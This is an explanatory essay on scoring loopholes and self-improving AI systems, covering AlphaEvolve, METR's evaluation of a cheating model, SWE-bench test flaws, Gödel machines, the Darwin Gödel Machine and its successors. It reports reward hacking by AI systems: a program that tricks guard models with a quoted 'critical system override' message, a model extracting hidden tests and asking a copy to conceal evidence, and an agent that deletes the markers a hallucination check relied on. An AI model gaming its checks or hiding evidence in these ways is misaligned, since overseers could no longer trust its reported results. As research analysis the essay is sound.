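In mathematics, people can often write the score as a formula instead of training a model to predict it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs, runs each new program and builds on those with the highest scores. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and did worse on the rest.

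One problem was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the mathematicians added up (2 − distance)² over all pairs and had AlphaEvolve minimise the total. A total of zero would solve the problem. Unlike a count of touching pairs, this total changes when two cylinders move closer without touching. The search got it down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, close enough to try proving that an exact solution exists nearby. With eight cylinders it got no lower than 0.003. The program also checked that the cylinders met inside a cube with sides of length 100, to stop the search from exploiting rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders.

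In another problem, Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every corner has four others equally far away. *Math discovery at scale*, a blog post by one of the team, reports that the first version of the checking program accepted distances that were only nearly equal, and that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding such loopholes. A search can pass such a check by putting several corners in almost the same place. The mathematicians therefore fixed the polygon's diameter at 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding the corners together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none with four.

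In a third problem, the program had to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid while leaving exactly one cell uncovered in each row and column. The instructions were to find a method that worked for every n, but programs were scored only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 16 and 25. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square and unreliable for other values.

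Some scores depended on cheap language models, which were easy to exploit. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking simple questions of a model that had been given it. The programs found wordings that made the model include the formula in its reply. Georgiev and colleagues then allowed only "yes" or "no" and counted anything else as "yes". This stopped the model from revealing the formula, but its answers were often wrong, so the score became noisy.

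In a logic puzzle, three guards stand before three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the $110, but they won only $83 on average because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes. After several rewordings, it produced a message telling the guard that a "critical system override" had suspended its personality and that it must now tell the truth. This message won $110 every time. The cheat therefore scored higher than a correct solution, which is the kind of pair that Skalse and colleagues' definition describes.

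A program can also exploit information that nobody meant to give it. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for a measure of progress for a procedure in algebraic geometry that removes singular points from a shape. Some early candidates relied on a count of certain objects the procedure had created so far, which changes as the procedure runs whether or not the shape gets simpler. The fix was to bar the measure from using any such record of past steps.

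### Benchmarks for language models

A benchmark with a pass/fail test for each task can fail in similar ways. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

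The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its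 rivals.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, and a model solves one by changing the code so that certain failing tests pass and other tests don't break. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. That is about a sixth of the whole benchmark, so bad tests could account for most of the remaining failures. A model could still raise its score on such problems by learning what the tests happen to require, without getting better at programming.

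### Whether repairs converge

People usually repair a score after noticing that something that isn't a solution scored well, or that a correct solution failed. An owner who rewards the cleaning robot only for the attic, and comes home to find the other rooms dirty, can add a point for the kitchen. If the robot never acts at random, there are only eight sets of rooms it could clean, and this one repair makes the proxy unhackable. If it may act at random, the theorem implies that no repair is complete until the proxy ranks every possible policy as the owner would. In practice the owner only has to close the loopholes the robot can find, but a better robot will find more of them.

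A mathematical score can be corrected by comparing it with an exact statement of the problem. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses ordinary computer arithmetic during the search, where small rounding errors don't matter much. At the end, it converts the result to fractions and checks every condition exactly, so a result that scored well only because of rounding errors would fail.

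The mathematicians who repaired the polygon score only had to recognise that corners crowded together were not what Erdős had asked for. They didn't have to know a solution, or even whether one exists. But writing a good score can take a lot of skill. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), another AlphaEvolve study, reports that the most creativity and expertise in the problem went into designing a score that changes smoothly as a candidate gets closer to meeting the constraints. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise relies on mathematicians to make sure the scores reflect the mathematics they intend.

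Software problems are seldom stated exactly, and attempts to repair their benchmarks haven't converged so far. SWE-bench Verified was meant to repair the original SWE-bench, whose tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explained. The 2026 audit found the same fault again. OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its 731 public tasks in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of that benchmark. An engineer repairing such a test has to allow for working programs quite unlike the original fix, which may be no easier than solving the problem.

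Repairing an evaluator also depends on someone noticing the exploit, which is harder when a system can interfere with the check itself, as the self-modifying Darwin Gödel Machine did. Replacing the evaluator instead still requires someone to judge whether the new one is better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

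## How a self-modifying system decides that a change is an improvement

When a system rewrites its own code, a bad change can do lasting harm because the altered code then makes the next change. One safeguard is to require a proof that a change will help before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time, and it can rewrite both. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs.

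The designer has to supply a utility function, which defines success. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect during the rest of its life,

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present time step, T is the last one and r is the reward at each step. E stands for an average over the ways the environment might behave. The designer also supplies axioms, the statements from which every proof starts. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what its initial code is, what is known about the environment, and which events bring rewards or costs. They also include the utility function and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability.

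The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it at a certain time will give higher utility than continuing to run the present code. If the searcher finds both in time to switch at that moment, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old software, including the proof searcher.

The machine searches for proofs by applying a version of Levin's universal search to programs that write proofs. It therefore starts with the same enormous slowdown, but it can replace its searcher if it proves that a faster one would be worth having. It couldn't apply Levin's method directly to its own behaviour, by trying each change and measuring the reward that followed, because it has only one lifetime and a full trial of a single change would use all of it.

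Schmidhuber proved that the machine's rewrites are optimal in the sense that, whenever it switches to a new program, switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This holds because the theorem the machine must prove before switching compares the new program with everything the present code would go on to do, including any better rewrites it would find later.

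Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. It could now adopt a rewrite that would double its hourly rate but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 2,000 points. If it kept searching, it would find a rewrite after 100 hours that triples its original rate, for a total of 100 + 900 × 3, or 2,800. Switching now is therefore worse than continuing to search, so the machine can't prove from true axioms that switching is better, even though it hasn't yet found the second rewrite. A hill-climber would have taken the first rewrite and stopped there.

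The proof only has to establish which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either, so it may be possible even though both depend on all the rewrites that the program might find later. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher run twice as fast and takes almost no time to install. The faster searcher can find whatever the slower one would have found, only sooner. The machine also doesn't need a separate proof that a change will make it better at improving itself, because the utility already includes everything that follows from the change.

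The theorem holds for any utility function that a designer can write down formally, so it can't show that the designer chose a good one. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. It may also change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. A designer who forgot to include something important therefore can't count on the machine to add it.

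The machine is also limited to what it can prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a computer can list the axioms. The machine therefore has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful from its axioms, and any whose proof would take more time or memory than it has. One can construct environments in which it never rewrites itself. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". I think this underrates what people do without proofs, since programmers routinely make changes they can't prove useful and keep the ones that work.

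### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs with tests. Its example of a change that nobody could prove useful in advance is adding a tool for running software tests, which might help one programming system and confuse another. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) works on coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. The language model stays the same, and DGM changes only the scaffold around it. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files.

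Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a benchmark task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
3. The system tests the child on coding tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it starts with 10 tasks and adds 50 more if the child can still edit code. The most promising agents get another 140.
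4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance that the system picks a particular parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the system is about ten times less likely to pick it. But once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely. The rule thus favours high scores while leaving every agent in the archive some chance, unless it already solves everything.

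After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

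Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. These comparisons used 50 Polyglot tasks instead of the full benchmark, which is why the full system's Polyglot score is higher here.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
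| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive reduced performance the most, because one bad change then impaired every later agent. Always modifying the best agent worked better, but it rules out paths through worse agents. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, much like the stepping stones that Lehman and Stanley describe.

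The comparison gave each version the same number of rounds, but the costs differed. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000. With twice the budget, the cheaper versions might have narrowed the gap a little. They probably wouldn't have closed it, because progress slowed early in the run when the first agent made all the changes.

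The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because changing one's own code is a coding task. In their experiment, the system did better when later agents made the changes, and 51.3% of the children could edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes. This gives the assumption some support, since it suggests that agents became better at modifying code as their scores rose. It doesn't establish that the higher-scoring of two agents in the archive will have the better descendants, which is the comparison that matters when the system picks a parent.

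### A gamed hallucination check

A self-modifying system may also be able to alter whatever its score depends on. Zhang and colleagues found this when using the DGM to stop a language model from inventing tool results. When a task's record was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had not run them.

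To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to the record each time the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating the record, so the check counted a hallucination. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, the first for avoiding hallucinations and the second for using tools in every call to the model.

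In a run of 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting reports of tool use that had never happened. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by removing the code that added the markers the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model still invented results, but it could no longer copy the markers, so the check found no hallucinations.

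Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and found that the agents cheated more often when the code wasn't hidden. Hiding it was not enough to prevent cheating, because the check depended on markers that the agents' own code produced. Requiring a proof wouldn't have helped either. If a Gödel machine had this score as its utility, removing the markers would increase its utility, and it might well be able to prove that.

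### Scoring an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested the DGM's assumption that an agent's benchmark score indicates its ability to improve itself. It did so on both the DGM and SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent that Maxime Robeyns and colleagues had published earlier that year. SICA always modifies the agent with the best score so far and tests each new agent on the whole set of tasks.

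Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, proposed judging an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. They took the term from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the performance expected of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. In symbols,

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)],

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and the maximum covers every agent a′ in the clade of a at the end. (This is the version in which the system can pick out the agent that really is best. In general, CMP uses the agent that the system would select.) E is an average over the ways the search might go if the system modifies a next. The value also depends on the rules by which the system chooses agents after that.

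Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks, and none of its descendants would do better. Agent B solves only 40%, but its best descendant would solve 60%. A's CMP is then 50% and B's is 60%, so B is the better agent to modify, although a system that goes by benchmark scores would select A.

Nobody can look up these values during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates them from the descendants an agent already has. It adds up all the tests that members of the clade have passed and divides by all the tests they have taken:

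estimated CMP = passes in the clade/(passes in the clade + failures in the clade).

For example, if an agent passed 4 of 10 tests and its two children passed 7 of 10 and 13 of 20, the clade has passed 24 of 40. The agent's estimated CMP is therefore 60%, although its own score is 40%.

The estimate is an average, while CMP concerns the best agent in the clade. HGM partly makes up for this by running more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives their results more weight in the average. Until an agent has children, it has only its own results, so HGM judges it by its benchmark score, as the DGM does.

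HGM chooses which agent to modify by drawing a random number for each one from a range centred roughly on its clade's pass rate, then taking the agent with the highest number. The range is narrower for clades that have taken more tests, so an agent whose clade has taken few is sometimes chosen by luck despite a lower pass rate. The ranges also narrow as the budget runs out. HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses the agent's own results instead of its clade's.

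HGM runs tests one at a time, while the DGM and SICA test each child on a batch of tasks as soon as they have made it. If a child fails its first nine tests, HGM can test another agent next, but the other two systems can run many more tests on the same child. HGM adds a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

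### Do benchmark scores predict better descendants?

After each system finished a run, Wang and colleagues recorded the best score among each agent's descendants. They then calculated how well each system's agent ratings correlated with these scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

HGM's estimate had an unfair advantage in this comparison because it pools the results of an agent's descendants, including the descendant whose score it must predict. Wang and colleagues removed this target leakage by excluding the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. In the example above, the best descendant is the child that passed 7 of 10 tests, so the score to predict is 70%. The corrected estimate uses only the other child, which gives 13/20, or 65%.

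In the weighted correlations below, an agent counts for more if its rating rests on more tests.

| Rating used by | SWE-bench, 60 tasks, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The DGM's assumption is therefore partly right, since agents with higher scores tend to have better descendants, but the relation is weak. On SWE-bench, based on squared weighted correlations, a straight-line prediction from the DGM's rating accounts for about 8% of the variation in descendants' performance, compared with 20% for SICA's rating and 61% for HGM's.

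These figures may exaggerate HGM's advantage, because Wang and colleagues calculated each system's correlation on the agents that system had produced. In this analysis, the ratings for the DGM and SICA are both an agent's benchmark score, yet their weighted correlations on SWE-bench are 0.285 and 0.444. The difference must come from the agents and how the systems tested them, which could also explain some of HGM's lead. Calculating all the ratings on a single set of agents would show whether it does. Without weighting, HGM's lead over SICA is small on SWE-bench but large on Polyglot.

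Wang and colleagues also compared the final agents. All three systems started from the same agent, used the same language models and had a budget of 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

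(On SWE-bench, SICA kept running into the limit on how much text its language model could take in, and made no further progress after 360 tests.)

HGM's lead over the DGM is about two tasks out of 60 on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The reduction in computing time is more impressive, at 2.4 times fewer CPU-hours on SWE-bench and 6.9 times fewer on Polyglot. Some of this reduction comes from choosing better parents, and some comes from starting a new job on each processor as soon as the last one finishes, which reduces idle time.

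### An oracle for clade metaproductivity

HGM has "Gödel" in its name because of a theorem that connects CMP with Schmidhuber's original machine. An oracle, in this context, is an imaginary device that gives the exact CMP of any agent. Wang and colleagues prove that a system with such an oracle could do everything a Gödel machine would do, under these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent matters.
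- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's chance of passing one doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses up exactly one unit of a known budget.

The machine also has an exact specification of its utility function. The original Gödel machine had only one lifetime, and the time it spent on proofs used up part of it, so these assumptions remove two of its main difficulties.

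In this setting, the machine has a parent and a child at every step and must decide which to modify next. It can't return to the one it rejects, so the final agent will come from the clade of the one it keeps. An agent's CMP is therefore exactly the final performance the machine can expect if it keeps that agent, and comparing the two CMPs is as good as having a proof that one choice is better. If they are equal, the machine keeps the parent, as Schmidhuber's original would.

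Suppose the parent solves 50% of tasks, the child solves 45%, and the budget allows three more modifications. For each agent, the oracle gives the percentage of tasks that the final agent would solve on average if the machine kept that one, say 52% for the parent and 60% for the child. The machine keeps the child, although the child currently solves fewer tasks.

This argument depends almost entirely on the oracle. To give those two numbers, the oracle needs information about how the rest of the search will turn out on average, including how well agents that don't exist yet will perform. It is a perfect progress signal, like the exact value function in reinforcement learning. The theorem explains why CMP is the right quantity to estimate, but it gives no guarantee for a system that only has an estimate. Unlike the machine in the theorem, HGM can also go back to any agent in its archive.

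HGM's estimate requires much less knowledge than the oracle does, but it depends on agents in the same clade resembling each other. If some of an agent's children do well, its other children should tend to do well too. The corrected correlations test this by using some branches of a clade to predict the best score in another. If self-modifications had unrelated effects, the performance of an agent's existing children wouldn't help predict that of its future ones, and HGM would be running tests that couldn't guide it.

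Even a perfect oracle for CMP would measure improvement only by the benchmark, because U is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent passes. An agent whose descendants learned to cheat on those tasks would have a high CMP. Some evidence suggests that HGM's gains extend beyond the tasks used in its search. In a longer run with all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent also solved 40.1% of 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that weren't used in the search, compared with 34.8% for the first agent.

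Zhang and colleagues found that gains could carry over to other language models, but unevenly. Their best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first agent on the same model. Their best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 36.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely more than the first agent's 35.6% on that model.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports a case in which HGM's gains on one benchmark mostly didn't carry over to others. Running HGM on Polyglot with a newer model raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%. But the resulting agent solved 13.3% of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, fewer than the first agent's 16.7%, and gained only slightly on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 41.7% to 43.3%. The test sets were small, and Liu and colleagues were comparing HGM with their own system, which bases some of its changes on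 comparisons between several attempts instead of on a single failure. That system reached 93.2% on Polyglot and also improved on the other two benchmarks, to 26.7% and 55.0%. So a search guided by one benchmark can produce more general improvements, but a rising score on that benchmark doesn't guarantee them.

In the DGM and HGM, people choose the benchmark and the rules for picking parents, and the agents can change neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the search procedure too, since it is also code, but they kept it fixed because of the cost. A Gödel machine may rewrite its search procedure and even its utility function, but it must justify each change by its current utility function. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a later system, revises its evaluators during the search.

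## Systems that revise their own measure of progress

A fixed evaluator can stop providing a useful signal during a long search. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote research papers, and a language-model reviewer accepted or rejected them. When the reviewer was kept fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 validation papers from the final writer, although conferences had accepted only half of the human-written papers in the study. At that point its verdicts no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones, just as a group of rollouts that all succeed gives a language model nothing to learn from.

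A fixed evaluator may also have loopholes, like the hallucination check that a Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated by deleting the markers it relied on. Many tasks have no evaluator at all. A program that reviews papers can be tested against conference decisions, but no benchmark covers a paper that a program has just written.

### Learning from one's own judgement

A system without an outside evaluator can grade its own work. This helps only if the outputs it accepts are better, on average, than all the outputs it produces. In 2024 Song and colleagues called the difference the generation–verification gap. If q(y) is the quality of an output y, the gap is

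E[q(y), over the outputs the model accepts] − E[q(y), over all its outputs].

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are right. That is about 27 percentage points above the model's overall accuracy, so training on the accepted answers should help. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, this gap is zero, however strict the model is. If it accepts 60% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound more confident, only 31% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them would probably make the model worse.

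A gap at the start may not last, because training changes both the answers and the judge. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families and a panel of three judges with a strict rule also accepted many of the errors.

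A second judge therefore helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Chen and colleagues represent the shared bias with a number λ, which is 0 if the second judge has none of the first judge's bias and 1 if it has all of it. If training has raised the first judge's bias in the system's favour by 10 points and λ is 0.5, the second judge will overstate the improvement by 5 points.

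Changing the judge during the search also makes progress harder to measure. If the old judge accepted 50% of outputs and the new one accepts 60%, the outputs may have improved, or the new judge may be more lenient.

### Replacing the evaluator between epochs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator only at certain checkpoints and tests each candidate on a fixed set of labelled cases, which Iacob and colleagues call the anchor. For paper reviewers, the anchor is a set of papers with known conference decisions. For proof graders, it is a set of Olympiad proofs graded by human experts. For code reviewers on the DeepSWE benchmark, it is a set of program changes that passed or failed the benchmark's tests.

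The search itself works like that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, including its use of clade metaproductivity. Each entry in the archive contains agents that do the tasks, agents that evaluate them and a meta-agent that can edit all of this code, including its own. The period between two checkpoints is called an epoch, and a full cycle goes as follows:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which grades the task agents' outputs for the whole epoch.
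2. Meanwhile the search produces altered evaluators and tests them on the anchor.
3. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps scores from fixed tests, and it keeps the papers, proofs and programs themselves, so the new evaluator can grade them if the search returns to the agents that made them.

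The anchor score is a deliberately cautious estimate, roughly the accuracy that the evaluator exceeds with 95% probability given its results so far. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 cases scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 85 of 100 scores about 0.78 and would win despite its lower raw accuracy.

Erasing the old scores keeps the system from mixing scores based on different standards. An agent that a lenient reviewer approved eight times out of ten may be worse than one that a strict reviewer approved five times out of ten. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, and the replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores piled up. Regrading old work takes extra computation, so the checkpoints come only when the number of evaluations doubles. With this schedule, a run of 12,288 evaluations needs at most 24,576 regradings,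 even if the system regrades everything at every checkpoint.

Under this procedure, if every anchor score is within 3 points of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 6 points less accurate than its predecessor. If the scores are exact, every replacement is an improvement, so an anchor of 100 equally weighted cases allows at most 100 replacements.

The anchor therefore limits how far the evaluators can improve. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor confines evaluators to its own decisions, and that a biased or noisy one lets them drift. The system can revise the evaluator that guides its search, but it judges each revision by labels it can't change. People supplied those labels, either directly or by writing the tests behind them.

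### Results with changing evaluators

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system evolved a coder together with a reviewer that graded every program change. The benchmark's own tests also scored the coder, so the reviewer was an additional signal. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the best coder solved 23 of the 28 tasks set aside for the final test (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best coder from a similar search with no evolving reviewer. At high effort, the difference shrank to one task. Each kind of search was run only once.

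The reviewer's verdicts probably had little to do with this gain. Every reviewer before the last one accepted nearly all program changes, including at least 80% of those that failed the tests, and the search produced its best coder while one of these lenient reviewers was in place. The last reviewer was better at telling good changes from bad, but much harsher. On changes that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewer, and 47% of the working ones, compared with 89%.

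Evolving a reviewer may also have helped by providing a second reason to improve the program it shared with the coder, and this may have been its main benefit. In this search, 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the two roles shared, or affected both roles at once. For example, an early change in the best coder's lineage made the reviewer read the repository before judging and gave the coder a checklist of what the task required.

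For papers, the evaluator's verdicts were the only signal the writers had. Iacob and colleagues gave the final papers to a panel of four automated reviewers. On average, the panel accepted 21.8% of the papers from the fixed-evaluator writer and 40.5% of those from the best Red Queen writer. That writer took about five times as much computation to find, but another Red Queen writer, found with about as much computation as the baseline, reached 38.8%.

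No person judged any of these papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on it. But the reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 86%. The results show that the papers became more acceptable to language models, but not whether a scientist would think them any better.

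The system's own grader affected the results more with proofs. A panel of three automated graders, including the Red Queen grader, gave the best Red Queen prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7 on 20 Olympiad problems, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the Red Queen grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system averaged 4.08.

### Correcting a lenient reviewer

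The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of those by the three AI writers. To counter this kind of leniency, Iacob and colleagues added an adversarial test. When a reviewer loses its place, the AI-written papers it accepted form a pool, and later candidates earn credit for rejecting them. A candidate's score is then

p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

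where p₊ is the share of accepted conference papers it accepts, p₋ is the share of rejected conference papers it rejects, and r is the share of the pool it rejects. A reviewer with 90% on the first, 80% on the second and only 20% on the third scores 0.70. One with 80%, 80% and 90% scores 0.825, so the search will prefer it even though it is less accurate on the human papers.

The search selected a stricter reviewer, which accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of the Red Queen writers' papers. Its accuracy on conference decisions was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier Red Queen reviewer and 88% for the lenient one.

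The pool has no labels, however, so every paper in it counts as one the reviewer should reject, whatever its quality. Iacob and colleagues describe the resulting reviewer as equally strict on human and machine work. But equal acceptance rates show equal strictness only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. If the AI-written papers are worse, the reviewer is still too lenient with them.

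### Tracking one's own performance

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the evaluation fixed and let the system rewrite its procedure for making changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that better agents are also better at editing themselves. This is less plausible outside coding, since an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at editing its code. A hyperagent therefore combines an agent that does the task with a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself.

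The system built a program to track its own performance. The program records the score of each new generation and calculates a trend, which is the average of the last five scores minus the average of the five before. If the last five average 0.61 and the previous five 0.55, the trend is +0.06.

The system also built a memory to store its conclusions. In a run on paper reviewing, one note recorded that generation 55 predicted 63% of conference decisions correctly but accepted only 25% of papers, while generation 64 predicted 61% correctly and accepted 53%. Generation 66 then fell to 52% accuracy and accepted 94% of papers. The next notes attributed this to an overcorrection and proposed rejecting borderline papers. The official score counted only correct predictions, so the system gave itself a more informative progress signal by also tracking the acceptance rate. But it could not change the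 official score or, in the main experiments, how the search picked parents.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agent had improved by moving it to a task it had never worked on, grading Olympiad proofs. They kept the meta agent fixed, let it produce up to 50 new task agents and measured how much better the best one was than the starting agent. Over five runs, the original meta agent had a median gain of zero. Meta agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics gained 0.62, starting from the same task agent. When only the evolved task agent was transferred and the original meta agent was used, the gain was 0.10.

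This is fairly direct evidence of a better improver, but the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain must come from fixing that. When Zhang and colleagues instead let the system keep modifying itself for 200 rounds, starting with the evolved agents led to a score of 0.64 and starting from scratch to 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance.

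### Better products and better improvers

A rising score doesn't show that a system is getting better at improving itself. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a loop in which every proposed change is useless. Suppose the loop tests 99 such changes, with a random error in each score that has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and accepts a change whenever it scores higher than the current version. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the loop will accept about four changes on average and report a gain of about 5 points, although nothing has improved. Testing the final system on new tasks would reveal this.

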